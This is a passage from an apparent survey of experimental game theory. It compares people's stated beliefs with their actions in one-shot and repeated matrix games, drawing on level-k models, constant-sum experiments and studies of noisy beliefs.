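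Game G1 from the previous section shows why no single level produces this combination. Suppose a Row player chooses B, the level-1 action, and says that Column will probably choose l. Only a level-2 Row expects l, and she plays M. Players at higher levels do choose B, but they expect m or r. If the Row player's stated belief is 0.7 on l and 0.15 each on m and r, her expected payoff is 65.6 from B and 71.9 from M, so she expects about six points less from B than from M. The cognitive hierarchy model doesn't produce the combination either, because its level-2 Row puts 0.73 on l and also plays M.

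The best-response rate compares each person's action with that same person's stated belief. Suppose half of the Row players were perfect level-1 players and half were perfect level-2 players. Half would choose B, the other half M, and the average belief in l would be 0.67. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that half of the subjects were ignoring their beliefs, although every subject was consistent. A mixed population could therefore explain a gap between average beliefs and average actions, but not why individuals so often failed to best-reply to their own stated beliefs.

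### One belief behind both tasks

But a mistake in either task can make a consistent person look inconsistent. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker therefore fitted one statistical model to the actions and the belief statements together. In such a model, each response comes from an unobserved, or latent, belief. The action is a noisy reply to that belief, and the stated belief is a noisy report of it. The researchers wanted to know whether one latent belief could account for both the action and the stated belief.

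In a simple version, Row has a latent belief p in a given game and chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(λU(a, p)), where U(a, p) is her expected payoff from a under p. This is the logit rule from the first section, with λ measuring how precisely she replies. If a quadratic scoring rule pays for her report r, her expected score is Σ(p − r)² lower than if she reported p. Under the same logit rule, she reports r with probability proportional to e^(−μΣ(p − r)²), so her reports scatter around p, and scatter less when μ is large.

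Consistency means that p is the same in both formulas. To test it, the analyst can fit the model once with a common p and once with a separate p for each task. The second version always fits at least as well because it has more free parameters. If it fits better by more than chance would explain, the analyst rejects the common belief. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker rejected consistency even after controlling for decision noise.

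Noise cannot explain every mismatch between actions and beliefs. In G1, if Row's latent belief is 0.7, 0.15, 0.15, M has the highest expected payoff. Under the logit rule, lowering λ makes her choices more even, but it never makes B more likely than M, and the probability of B stays below a third however noisy her choices are. The model could not reproduce data in which most people with this belief chose B.

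If her latent belief were uniform, B would be easy to explain. But her reports would then scatter around the centre of the belief simplex, leaning towards l, m and r about equally often. Random error would not consistently favour Column's level-1 action across games.

A compromise latent belief could fit both Row's action and her reports. If she puts 0.5 on l and 0.25 on each of the others, B is still her best reply (67.3, against 59.8 for M), and her reports would lean towards l. A moderate lean in Row's reports is therefore no evidence of inconsistency. Column has much less room for compromise. As the previous section showed, her level-1 action l stops being the best reply once she gives B more than about 42 percent, with the rest split evenly, so even a report of one half on B is too high. The joint test is more convincing than any single example because a compromise has to work in all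 fourteen games at once.

The test rejects the combination of the common belief with two other assumptions, namely that people care about their own expected payoff and that their errors have roughly the assumed shape. The common belief could therefore still hold if one of the other assumptions is false, as several of the explanations below propose.

### Why the two tasks might come apart

One explanation, which is how Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker interpret their data, is that people look at the game differently in the two tasks. The payoff tables show how this could happen. Row needs only her own payoffs to find her level-1 action. To find what a level-2 player expects, she needs only Column's payoffs, because Column's level-1 action is the one with the highest average payoff for Column. In G1 she can average her own payoffs in each of her three rows and choose B, then do the same with Column's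 payoffs in each of the three columns and predict l.

If this is what people do, their beliefs are "deeper" only in a limited sense. A person can state a level-2 belief without taking the second step of working out her own best reply to it. She skips that step when she chooses an action because nothing forces her to think about Column first.

Evidence on attention fits this well. Alempaki and colleagues review experiments that track which payoffs people look at. They report that people choosing an action often look disproportionately at their own payoffs, and that a non-negligible fraction never look at the opponent's. Someone who ignores the opponent's payoffs can still play level 1, but needs to consider them to predict sensibly what the opponent will do.

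Another possible explanation is that people don't try very hard when they choose. An experiment by Alempaki and colleagues bears directly on this. In each of eight games, 100 subjects first ranked the payoff pairs in the table from best to worst, then estimated how many of the ten people in the other role would choose each action. They then chose their own action with both sets of answers still on the screen. Another 94 subjects played the same games without first ranking payoffs or estimating others' choices.

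The preparation didn't help much, although it should have if people neglect their beliefs only because they haven't stopped to form any. The prepared subjects best-replied to their stated beliefs 54 percent of the time. Overall, they chose no differently from the others, and in particular they did not choose more sophisticated actions.

This is strong evidence that a bit of prompting wouldn't fix the problem, but it doesn't rule out shallow effort. Subjects still had to do the arithmetic themselves, and fully comparing three actions takes nine multiplications. They also made fewer mistakes when mistakes would cost them more money, as noisy-response models like QRE predict and as one would expect of people who calculate roughly and notice only large differences. I suspect rough arithmetic explains a good deal of the inconsistency in these games, though it alone wouldn't make beliefs look more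 strategic than actions.

The ranking task also tested whether subjects were pursuing something other than their own money. When Alempaki and colleagues used each person's ranking in place of the cash payoffs, the best-response rate rose from 54 to 57 percent. Nearly all the gain came from subjects who disliked unequal payoffs, whose rate rose from 54 to 61 percent. The rate for subjects who showed no concern for the other player's earnings stayed at 55 percent. Social preferences therefore matter for some people but don't explain most failures to best-respond.

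### Whether the measurement is at fault

Subjects may have acted on their true beliefs but misreported them. Risk aversion is the usual explanation for such misreporting, but it would bias reports in the opposite direction from what Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found. Under a quadratic scoring rule, it pulls reports towards the uniform belief, which can make actions look inconsistent with beliefs when they are not. For example, a Row player in G1 who puts probability 0.7 on l and correctly plays M might report only 0.55, and B would then look like her best reply. This bias produces people who act like level 2 and report beliefs closer to level 1, whereas the reported beliefs in the study were more strategic than the actions.

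Hedging is a more awkward possibility. If an experiment pays for both the action and the forecast, a cautious person can use the forecast as insurance. In G1, a Row player who chooses B does worst when Column plays l, so she could shift her reported forecast towards l to collect some forecast money if that happens. She would then look like a level-1 player with a level-2 belief, even if she thought Column's three actions were equally likely.

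Experimenters can remove this motive by paying for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random. Alempaki and colleagues paid for a single task in a single game. Instead of using the quadratic rule, they paid a flat £5 if the subject's estimate for one randomly chosen action was exactly right. Their subjects' best-response rate was still only 54 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the games and subjects differed, but it suggests that neither hedging nor the quadratic rule is the main reason for such low rates.

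Other biases could push beliefs in the direction that Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker observed. Bauer and Wolff (2018) estimated several distortions in reported beliefs and corrected for them. They concluded that uncorrected reports typically make people's game-theoretic thinking look better than it is. The distortions they consider include the consensus effect, the tendency to expect others to do what one does oneself.

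The consensus effect could mislead an experimenter in a symmetric game, where both players face the same choices and payoffs. A level-1 player picks the action with the highest average payoff. If she then assumes that her opponent will do as she did, she reports a belief that the opponent will play the level-1 action. This is the level-2 belief, but she has reached it without thinking about the opponent's incentives. In a game like G1, the two players' actions have different names and payoffs, so a player has no obvious "same action" to project onto her opponent, and the consensus effect is a less natural explanation.

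The wording of the payment instructions may also matter. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) cites an experiment in which Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) compared two ways of explaining a scoring rule that pays in lottery tickets. Subjects reported more accurate beliefs when told that honesty would maximise their expected payment than when given the details of the payments.

The opposite worry is that people choose first and then state whatever belief makes the choice look reasonable. This was an objection to Nyarko and Schotter's result, but it is much weaker here. Anyone who successfully did this would have chosen a best reply to their stated belief, and subjects in the fourteen games did so only about half the time.

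Wolff and Folli offer another explanation: people are unsure what they believe and form a different estimate each time they need one. The section after next covers noisy beliefs of this kind. Of these explanations, the difference in attention seems to me the best for the gap between levels, because it predicts which task will look more strategic. Biased reports could explain part of the gap, but we can't tell from the fourteen games how much.

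### Whether asking for beliefs changes play

All of this assumes that people who state beliefs play as they would have without being asked. If the question itself makes them think about the opponent, the experimenter is studying play that the question produced. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that their elicitation procedure had mostly insignificant effects on subsequent actions.

Subjects best-responded to their stated beliefs more often when they stated them before choosing actions, 59 percent of the time against 52. This can be consistent with the previous result, because stating a belief could bring some people's actions into line with it while leaving the overall frequency of each action almost unchanged. Even these subjects, who had just been thinking about their opponents, went against their own forecasts in about four games out of ten.

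Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, did find a change in play. They used a repeated game with very lopsided payoffs, in which one unit was worth 20 cents:

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Up** | 19, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If Row thinks Column will choose Left with probability q, she expects 19q from Up and 1 − q from Down, so Up is better whenever q is above 5 percent. Column can win at most one unit, so neither of his actions has a similar appeal. In equilibrium, he plays Left only 5 percent of the time, and Row plays Up half the time.

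Each pair played 36 rounds. In 40 pairs, nobody had to predict anything. In 46 pairs, players guessed before each round which action their partner would choose, with no reward for being right. In another 46, they reported a probability and earned up to 10 cents under a quadratic scoring rule. Rutström and Wilcox chose these numbers after simulating the experiment to make sure it could detect a difference of reasonable size. They point out that earlier studies may have missed effects because they had too little data.

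Eliciting beliefs changed how the Row players played but not how the Column players did. Rutström and Wilcox (2009), the published version, adds that the change occurred only in early rounds, and with the scoring rule but not with the simpler guessing task. When Row players had to report probabilities, models of learning from the partner's past play also fitted their choices better, and the beliefs they seemed to start with were more realistic.

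Rutström and Wilcox conjecture that a prize of 19 attracts people to Up more or less automatically, and that having to put a number on the partner's next move makes them deliberate, which weakens the attraction. Column has no such large prize, so deliberating makes little difference to him. This would explain why the effect appears for only one of the two players. It might also explain why Nyarko and Schotter found no effect in their game, where the payoffs were much more even.

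They also question whether a stated belief should be treated as the person's true belief. A person may feel inclined towards an action without being aware of any belief behind it, and then has to estimate her own belief when asked. An observer can also estimate it from her partner's past actions. In Rutström and Wilcox's data, beliefs inferred this way could predict choices better than stated beliefs did, the opposite of what Nyarko and Schotter found. In one-shot games without feedback there are no past actions, so the experimenter has only the stated beliefs and whatever can be inferred from the choices.

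The wider evidence is mixed. Rutström and Wilcox list several earlier experiments in which asking for beliefs changed play, mostly in games with a dominance-solvable or otherwise clear-cut equilibrium, and three that found no significant effect, including the fourteen-game study. A survey by Schotter and Trevino (2014) concludes that elicitation seems not to be too intrusive. But Hoffmann (2014), in *The Effect of Belief Elicitation Game Play*, found that it significantly increased equilibrium play in two-player games that can be solved by repeatedly deleting dominated actions. A major reason was that subjects chose fewer dominated actions. This is a little surprising, because avoiding a dominated action requires no belief about the opponent. Being asked for their beliefs may have made subjects read the payoff table more carefully.

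Rutström and Wilcox's results are a concern for one-shot experiments because the effect appeared in early rounds and then went away, and a subject who meets fourteen new games never gets past the early rounds of any of them. However, few experiments have a prize nineteen times as large as the alternative, as theirs did. And if asking for beliefs does make people choose more thoughtfully, it should bring their actions closer to their beliefs, so the gap that Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found would, if anything, be wider among people who chose before being asked.

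## Beliefs in simpler constant-sum games (Rey-Biel, 2009)

The fourteen-game study does not show how much of the inconsistency came from the particular games. Rey-Biel (2005), in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, collected actions and beliefs in games of the same size, with very different results. About 80 percent of actions were equilibrium actions, compared with 35 percent in the fourteen games. In Rey-Biel's games, 73 percent of actions were best replies to the subject's own stated beliefs.

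In a constant-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to the same total in every cell of the table, which removes some common reasons for departing from equilibrium. Neither player can give up some money to raise the total. Giving the opponent an extra pound always costs a player a pound, so she won't do it if she cares more about her own money than about his.

The published article, *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009), covers ten games, not all of them constant-sum. Its overall rates are somewhat lower, at 70.2 percent for equilibrium play and 67.2 percent for best replies, but equilibrium play in the constant-sum games was again high, at 78 percent. The game-by-game figures below come from the working papers, where all ten games are constant-sum.

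### The design

The subjects were 80 students at University College London, nearly all without training in economics or game theory. Half played as Row and half as Column. They played each three-by-three game once, on paper, with no feedback. The two players' payoffs in every cell added up to £12, and each game had a single equilibrium, in which neither player randomises.

Repeated deletion of dominated actions solves eight of the ten games. In the easiest two, 1R and 1C, one player has an action that is best whatever the opponent does, and the other needs two rounds of deletion. The next four games take two rounds for one player and three for the other. The hardest two, 4R and 4C, take three rounds for one player and four for the other. The remaining two games, NR and NC, have no dominated actions.

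Rey-Biel names three differences between his experiment and the fourteen-game study. His games were constant-sum. His belief question asked how many of the ten people in the other role would choose each action, instead of asking for probabilities about one opponent. His payoffs were stated in pounds, as small whole numbers that were almost all single digits.

At the end, subjects received their earnings from both tasks in one randomly drawn game. A quadratic scoring rule paid up to £2 for the forecast. Subjects could guarantee themselves at least £1.26 by forecasting 4, 3 and 3, but only 5.9 percent of forecasts were this close to uniform.

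Half the subjects stated their beliefs in each game before acting, while the other half chose all ten actions before hearing about the belief task. Rey-Biel found no effect of the order on actions. However, the longer thesis version of *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* notes that with ten people per group, the test can't distinguish a 3–2–5 split across the three actions from a 1–7–2 split.

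### What the levels predict in one game

Game 4R shows how far these games can separate level-k from equilibrium.

| Row plays | Row's payoff against L | against C | against R | Column's payoff from L | from C | from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| **M** | 5 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| **D** | 7 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Against uniform play, Row averages 2.33 from U, 6.67 from M and 8.33 from D, so a level-1 Row plays D. Column averages 6.67 from L, 5 from C and 7 from R, so a level-1 Column plays R. A level-2 Row expects R and plays D, which earns 10, compared with 1 from U and 4 from M. A level-2 Column expects D and plays L, which earns 5, compared with 4 from C and 2 from R. D and L are the equilibrium because they are best replies to each other.

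| | Row expects | Row plays | Column expects | Column plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1/3 each | D | 1/3 each | R |
| L2 | R | D | D | L |
| L3 and equilibrium | L | D | D | L |

In this game 87.5 percent of Row players chose D, as both equilibrium and every level predict. The models differ in the beliefs they predict for Row. On average, Row players put 53 percent on L (the equilibrium action), 33 percent on R (Column's level-1 action) and 14 percent on C. For Column, level 2 and equilibrium predict the same action and the same belief.

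If each person held one of the beliefs in the table, individual forecasts would be either uniform or certain. Over all ten games, 5.9 percent were uniform, 11.1 percent put all ten opponents on one action, and the other 83 percent did neither. Exact level-k beliefs were also rare in the thirteen games of *S Equilibrium* (2023), where they made up 3.7 percent of the total. But equilibrium also matches few of the forecasts in these ten games exactly, because it too requires certainty about the opponent's action. The models therefore have to be compared by which way people's beliefs leaned.

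### Equilibrium against each level

The table gives the share of actions that fit each model, and the average weight subjects put on the action that a player of that type would expect. (Rey-Biel labels the weights by the opponent's type, so the figure listed there under L1 is the one that tests the level-2 belief.)

| | Actions that fit | Weight on the expected action |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 50% | – |
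| L2 | 66% | 48% |
| L3 | 67% | 52% |
| Equilibrium | 80% | 58% |

The closest rival in actions, at 70 percent, was a type who ignores the opponent's dominated actions and treats the rest as equally likely.

These totals are hard to interpret because the predictions overlap so much. Ten games with two roles make twenty different decisions. In nine of them the equilibrium action is also the level-1 action, and in sixteen it is a best reply for a level-2 player, counting ties. Only one decision, Column's in game 2R, has an equilibrium action that neither level would choose. (There, 70 percent of subjects played the equilibrium action and 30 percent the action that both levels predict.)

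Rey-Biel also reports that 70 percent of subjects chose the equilibrium action in at least eight games. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a level-2 Row player who never made a mistake would choose it in exactly eight.

The decisions that do separate the models are still clear evidence against level 2. A level-2 Row player departs from equilibrium in games 3C and NR, but only 15 percent of Row players made that choice in 3C and 5 percent in NR. At most 5 percent of Row players can therefore have followed level 2 in every game, and at most 20 percent of Column players. By the same reasoning, at most 5 percent of Row players and 12.5 percent of Column players can have consistently followed level 1. Allowing for occasional errors would raise these limits, but not by enough to make either level typical in these games.

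Level 1 does much better at explaining departures from equilibrium. The thesis version counts 163 non-equilibrium choices, of which 98 (60 percent) were level-1 actions. This share understates the pattern, because 56 of the 163 came in decisions where the level-1 action was the equilibrium action, so a departure could not be level 1. In the other eleven decisions, subjects departed from equilibrium 107 times, 98 of them by choosing the level-1 action. This is partly because the remaining action was dominated in four of these decisions, and people seldom choose dominated actions. Rey-Biel suggests that people may fall back on level 1 when they have no particular idea what the opponent will do.

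Subjects expected more level-1 play than there was. In those eleven decisions, they put 51 percent probability on the opponent's equilibrium action and 34 percent on the opponent's level-1 action, while the actual shares were 76 and 22 percent. Stated beliefs had looked more strategic than actions in the fourteen games, but here they looked, if anything, less strategic, although average forecasts will usually be more evenly spread across actions than actual play if people are unsure what to expect.

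### Why equilibrium did so well

The new belief question and the small payoffs probably don't explain much of the result, because Alempaki and colleagues used both in non-constant-sum games and found a best-response rate of only 54 percent.

There is better evidence that constant-sum payoffs matter. In the 2009 article, equilibrium play was 78 percent in the constant-sum games and 70.2 percent overall, so it must have been below 70 percent in the rest. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, found a similar difference in the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let it continue. Subjects acted on their stated beliefs more often in a constant-sum version than in the usual version, where both players can gain if the game continues.

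Level-k cannot explain such an effect. Suppose an experimenter adds £5 to Row's payoff whenever Column plays L. All of Row's actions gain the same amount against L, so her best reply to any belief does not change, and neither do the level-k and equilibrium predictions, but the outcomes under L are now better for the pair. Garcia-Galocha, Iñarra and Iriberri (2022), in *Do Nonstrategic Considerations Matter for Behavior in Games?*, compared three-by-three games that differed only in this way, some of them constant-sum. Play changed for at least one of the two roles, and it changed most when the added payments altered which outcomes were efficient. In constant-sum games this attraction is absent because every outcome gives the pair the same total, which may be a large part of why equilibrium predicts well in them.

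Fairness concerns seem to have played little part. In half of Rey-Biel's sessions, each game had a cell that paid both players £6, and in the other half that cell paid £7 and £5. Neither actions nor beliefs differed detectably between the two sets of sessions, but this is a mild test because the payoffs in that cell changed by only £1 per player.

The games may also have been easier. Subjects found the equilibrium about 76 percent of the time in the two easiest games and 83 percent in 4R and 4C, which take more rounds of deletion. If they were finding it by deleting dominated actions, the rate should have fallen as the number of rounds rose. Best replies to stated beliefs, however, averaged 79 percent in the eight games that deletion solves, and 50 and 55 percent in NR and NC, about the same as in the fourteen games. A dominant action is the best reply to any belief, so a subject who plays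 one looks consistent whatever belief they state. Some of the high best-response rate therefore comes from the structure of the games.

Rey-Biel warns that NR and NC are unusual, because each gives at least one player an action with a fixed payoff. In NR, Column earns £7 from C whatever Row does:

| Row plays | Column's payoff from L | from C | from R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| **M** | 7 | 7 | 7 |
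| **D** | 10 | 7 | 5 |

Column's equilibrium action, C, guarantees him £7, but it is a best reply only if he is certain that Row will play M. If he is not certain, L has an expected payoff above £7 when he thinks D is more likely than U, and R does otherwise. Column players gave M an average probability of only 60 percent, and R's expected payoff at their average belief was £7.30. Even so, 52.5 percent chose C, and only 40 percent best-replied to their stated beliefs. It is hard to see the choice of C as equilibrium reasoning, and a simpler explanation seems to be that these players wanted the guaranteed £7.

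Caution could also explain equilibrium play in all ten games, because in constant-sum games like these the equilibrium action is the one with the highest minimum payoff. In 4R, for example, Row's worst outcomes are 1 from U, 4 from M and 7 from D, so a cautious player picks D without predicting what Column will do. She needs to know only her own payoffs, so her task is no harder in games that take more rounds of deletion to solve. Rey-Biel acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish this rule from equilibrium reasoning.

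Some people do use the rule. Rey-Biel ran a second experiment with the same payoff tables, in which the second player saw the first player's choice before replying. When asked afterwards how they had decided, 65 percent of first movers said they had predicted the second mover's best reply, and 22.5 percent said they had compared the lowest payoffs. One player in the second group, a student of Russian history, had found the lowest number in each row and picked the row where it was highest.

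Second movers in that experiment chose their best reply 94 percent of the time. They faced the same payoffs as players in the simultaneous games, so neither generosity nor trouble reading the table can account for much of the inconsistency in those games. Unlike those players, second movers didn't have to form a belief and weigh three possible payoffs by it.

Subjects also predicted each other fairly well. Three quarters of them rated their opponents' most common action as the most likely in at least six of the ten games. This makes it unlikely that caution alone explains the results, although people who choose the safest action and expect others to do the same would also forecast well in these games. Subjects who forecast badly tended to lose more by failing to best-reply (the correlation was 0.56), and Rey-Biel suggests that subjects may have expected opponents to choose much as they did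 themselves. Separating caution from equilibrium reasoning would require games in which the safest action is not the equilibrium action. That cannot happen in a constant-sum game that has an equilibrium in unrandomised actions and a single safest action for each player.

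## Noisy beliefs and the failure to best-respond (Friedman and Ward, and three related experiments)

Wolff and Folli suggest that people often act against their stated beliefs because they form a new estimate each time they need one. An experimenter who asks about each game only once can't detect this, so Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked about each game five times.

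### Six games that differ in one number

Only one payoff, X, changes from game to game. It takes the values 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 and 1.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: U** | X, 0 | 0, 20 |
| **Player 1: D** | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

If Player 1 gives L probability p, he expects Xp from U and 20(1 − p) from D. So U is his best reply when p is above 20/(20 + X), which is 20 percent at X = 80 and 95 percent at X = 1. Player 2's payoffs don't depend on X. She should play R if she thinks U is more likely than D, and L if she thinks D is more likely.

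In the main treatment, 110 students first chose actions in 20 rounds. They then learned about the belief task. In each of 40 further rounds, they stated a probability for the recorded first-stage choice of a randomly drawn player and chose an action against that choice, so all five statements about a game referred to the same event. Subjects got no feedback, and other games separated the repetitions of each game. To limit the effect of risk aversion, subjects earned percentage-point chances of winning $10 for their actions and were also paid by lottery for their beliefs.

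### What each level expects as X changes

Against uniform play, Player 1 expects X/2 from U and 10 from D, so a level-1 Player 1 plays U when X is above 20 and D when X is below 20. A level-1 Player 2 expects 10 from either action and is indifferent in all six games. If indifferent players choose each action with equal probability, the levels for X above 20 are as follows.

| Level | Player 1 expects | Player 1 plays | Player 2 expects | Player 2 plays |
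|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1/2 each | U | 1/2 each | L or R |
| L2 | 1/2 each | U | U | R |
| L3 | R | D | U | R |
| L4 | R | D | D | L |

For X below 20, U and D trade places, as do L and R. Because of the tie, neither actions nor beliefs distinguish a level-2 Player 1 from a level-1 Player 1. If the model instead allows any belief over tied actions, a level-2 Player 1 and a level-3 Player 2 may each expect anything, so the model makes no prediction for either.

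The results below are in percent. First-stage actions include those of 54 further subjects who never stated beliefs.

| X | 80 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2's median forecast of U | 80 | 69 | 33 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| U chosen, first stage | 50 | 42 | 51 | 40 | 40 | 31 |
| U chosen, second stage | 38 | 39 | 65 | 61 | 51 | 49 |
| Player 1's median forecast of L | 20 | 33 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 74 |
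| L chosen, first stage | 27 | 25 | 66 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| L chosen, second stage | 21 | 22 | 74 | 79 | 83 | 82 |

Player 2 looks like a level-2 player. She expects U when X is large and D when it is small, and she usually replies accordingly. Player 1's forecasts lean the way a level-3 player's would, and his actions are a mixture.

The level-k beliefs in this table change only once, when X crosses 20, while the stated beliefs change gradually. A mixture of level-1 and level-2 players can't easily explain this. On average, Player 2s put a probability of 66 percent on the action that level 1 would choose at X = 10, 76 percent at X = 80 and 85 percent at X = 1. If every Player 2 had either a uniform belief (level 1) or a certain one (level 2), the share at level 2 would have to be 32, 52 and 70 percent in these games, even though the same people played all three.

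A level-2 player who expects level-1 opponents to make mistakes would fit the forecasts much better. Suppose she thinks they choose each action with probability proportional to its average payoff. She then gives U a probability of X/(X + 20), which is 80, 67, 33, 20, 9 and 5 percent in the six games, close to the median forecast in each. Some of that fit may be luck, but it suggests that people expect opponents to respond to the size of the payoffs. In the first version of the paper, Friedman and Ward fitted a related model, a cognitive hierarchy whose players expect payoff-sensitive errors from others, and it could explain most subjects' belief patterns.

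### Noise in beliefs and noise in actions

The gap between a subject's highest and lowest of five stated beliefs about the same game averaged 25 percentage points for Player 1 and 21 for Player 2, or about 23 overall. Learning explains little of this gap. Average beliefs showed no trend over the session, and removing each subject's own trend reduced the average gaps only to 21 and 18 points.

When Player 2's forecast of U was one point higher than her average for that game, she was about 0.4 to 1 percentage point less likely to play L. This was true even for forecasts far from 50 percent, where a small change does not alter the best reply. If subjects had a fixed belief and reported it carelessly, these deviations should not predict their actions, so Friedman and Ward conclude that the underlying beliefs themselves vary. The same correlation would appear if subjects had already chosen an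 action and stated a forecast to match it, though they had to state the forecast first and rarely revised it.

Friedman and Ward compare the two kinds of noise by switching off one at a time. For example, at X = 80, a Player 1 might state the probability of L five times, as 10, 15, 25, 30 and 35 percent. With noise in his replies switched off, he always best-replies, playing D after the two lowest statements and U after the other three, so noise in his beliefs alone predicts U 60 percent of the time. To switch off belief noise, they replace all five statements with the median, 25 percent, and predict his choices from a model of noisy replies fitted to his own data. They then compare both predictions with how often he actually chose U.

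For Player 1, each version's predictions were off from the actual frequency by 11 percentage points on average. For Player 2, the version with only noisy actions was off by 13 points and the version with only noisy beliefs by 16. Random choice would be off by 36 points for Player 1 and 41 for Player 2. Four Player 2 subjects almost always chose the worse action, presumably from confusion. Without them, the noisy-belief version was slightly more accurate than the noisy-action version, with an error of 9 points against 10. The noisy-belief version predicted Player 2's choices well, given that none of its parameters were fitted to them.

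The result matters for estimates of level-k, which usually attribute all the noise to actions. Friedman and Ward give a hypothetical example of two games with the same difference in payoffs between actions. People choose the better action 60 percent of the time in the first game, where which action is better depends on what the opponent does, and 95 percent of the time in the second, where one action is dominant. A model with noise only in actions, fitted to the first game, would predict 60 percent in both.

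Beliefs that vary between rounds don't by themselves explain why a player's action conflicts with the belief he stated in the same round. If both reflect the same belief, as Friedman and Ward assume, the conflict must come from noise in choosing the action or misreporting of the belief. Player 1 best-replied to his stated beliefs 64 percent of the time, and Player 2 did so 85 percent.

### The axioms

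Friedman and Ward tested four assumptions, or axioms, that models of noisy play make. Two concern actions:

- Responsiveness: people choose an action more often when its expected payoff rises.
- Monotonicity: people choose the better action more than half the time.

The other two concern beliefs:

- Belief-responsiveness: forecasts of an action rise when opponents choose it more often.
- Unbiasedness: the median forecast equals the opponents' actual frequency.

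QRE adopts the axioms about actions and assumes that beliefs are correct. Friedman (2022) introduced noisy belief equilibrium in *Stochastic Equilibria*. This model adopts the axioms about beliefs and assumes that players best-respond to their beliefs. In the X games the two models allow exactly the same action frequencies, so only beliefs can distinguish them.

The 2024 version of the paper rejects only unbiasedness, and only for Player 2. Her median forecasts were too extreme in every game, by 18 to 30 points. This is evidence against any equilibrium model with unbiased beliefs, but level-k would predict it if Player 2 is at level 2 and many of her opponents are at level 3.

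The evidence on monotonicity is less clear. Friedman and Ward reported in their 2020 version that Player 1 violated it. At X = 80, for example, U is the best reply once Player 1 assigns L a probability above 20 percent, but subjects did not choose U more than half the time until their forecasts reached about 35 percent. With a forecast of 30 percent, U earns 24 points on average and D only 14, but D has a 70 percent chance of earning something.

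The later version attributes this to concave utility, where each extra point is worth less than the last. One curve fitted to all Player 1 subjects removes nearly all the violations. But by the paper's formula, that curve makes a 1 percent chance of the $10 prize worth about 55 percent as much as a 20 percent chance, which is hard to believe as a preference. It seems more likely that people looked for the action that would probably win something and paid too little attention to how much it would win.

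### A measure of sophistication

Two dominance-solvable games appeared at fixed points in the sequence of games. In the one below, D is dominant for Player 1. Player 2's best reply to D is L, but her best reply to uniform play is R, which gives her an average of 12 compared with 10 for L.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: U** | 6, 0 | 0, 20 |
| **Player 1: D** | 8, 20 | 20, 4 |

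Friedman and Ward measure Player 1's sophistication by the probability he gives to his opponent playing L, since she plays L only if she anticipates D. The other game swaps the roles, which gives the same measure for Player 2. Player 1 subjects averaged 56 percent and Player 2 subjects 33 percent. But both groups gave about 85 percent probability to opponents playing a dominant action when the opponents had one.

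Under strict level-k, a level-1 player would say 50 percent here, a level-2 player 0 and a level-3 player 100. An average of 33 percent could come from a mixture of levels 1 and 2, but an average of 56 percent requires some people at level 3 or above. Since the experimenters assigned roles at random, the role itself must have caused the difference, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a person's level is a fixed trait.

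Friedman and Ward propose that the bias arises because unusual payoffs attract attention, and they keep this explanation in a 2025 version. In their account, both players look first at Player 1's large prize. Player 2 replies to it and stops there, while Player 1 has to consider how Player 2 will reply. Player 1 subjects also took longer than Player 2 subjects to state their beliefs in all six games. The explanation is plausible, but Friedman and Ward proposed it after seeing the pattern of bias.

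Stating beliefs also shifted Player 1's play in the second stage away from the level-1 action and towards the level-3 action (see the table of results), but changed Player 2's play little. A control group that played both stages without stating beliefs did not shift. Rutström and Wilcox had likewise found that stating beliefs affected play only for the player with lopsided payoffs.

### Best-response rates across studies

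Wolff and Folli collect best-response rates from seven studies. Four have not been mentioned so far: Danz, Fehr and Kübler (2012) and Hyndman and colleagues (2012) used repeated games, Ivanov (2011) used one-shot games, and Manski and Neri (2013) used a hide-and-seek game. The table adds two more experiments. Its last column applies the same rough correction as for the fourteen games, giving the share of choices that would have to be deliberate best replies if all the others were random.

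| Study | Actions per player | Best-response rate | Random choice | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 50% | 78% |
| Friedman and Ward, Player 2 | 2 | 85% | 50% | 70% |
| Rey-Biel, constant-sum | 3 | 69% | 33% | 54% |
| Ivanov | 3 | 68% | 33% | 52% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Hyndman and colleagues (2012) | 3 | 66% | 33% | 49% |
| Rey-Biel, other games | 3 | 65% | 33% | 48% |
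| Danz and colleagues | 3 | 63% | 33% | 45% |
| Hyndman and colleagues (2012) | 4 | 56% | 25% | 41% |
| Alempaki and colleagues | 3 | 54% | 33% | 31% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Friedman and Ward, Player 1 | 2 | 64% | 50% | 28% |
| Ivanov | 2 | 57% | 50% | 14% |

The number of actions explains little, since games with two actions are at both the top and the bottom of the table. The most informative comparison is between Friedman and Ward's two rows, because both come from the same experiment, which assigned roles randomly. Player 2 only had to decide which action was more likely, while Player 1 had to weigh probabilities against unequal prizes. At X = 2 and X = 1, where the prizes were most unequal, Player 1's best-response rate was only 54 percent, hardly better than chance.

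### Beliefs as samples

Wolff and Folli expect people to be less certain of their beliefs, and so less consistent, in complicated games. In their model, a person has a distribution of possible beliefs but can't calculate its average. She draws one belief from the distribution when she chooses an action and another when she reports her belief, and treats each as the truth. Her action can therefore conflict with her reported belief even if it is a best response to the belief she drew when choosing it.

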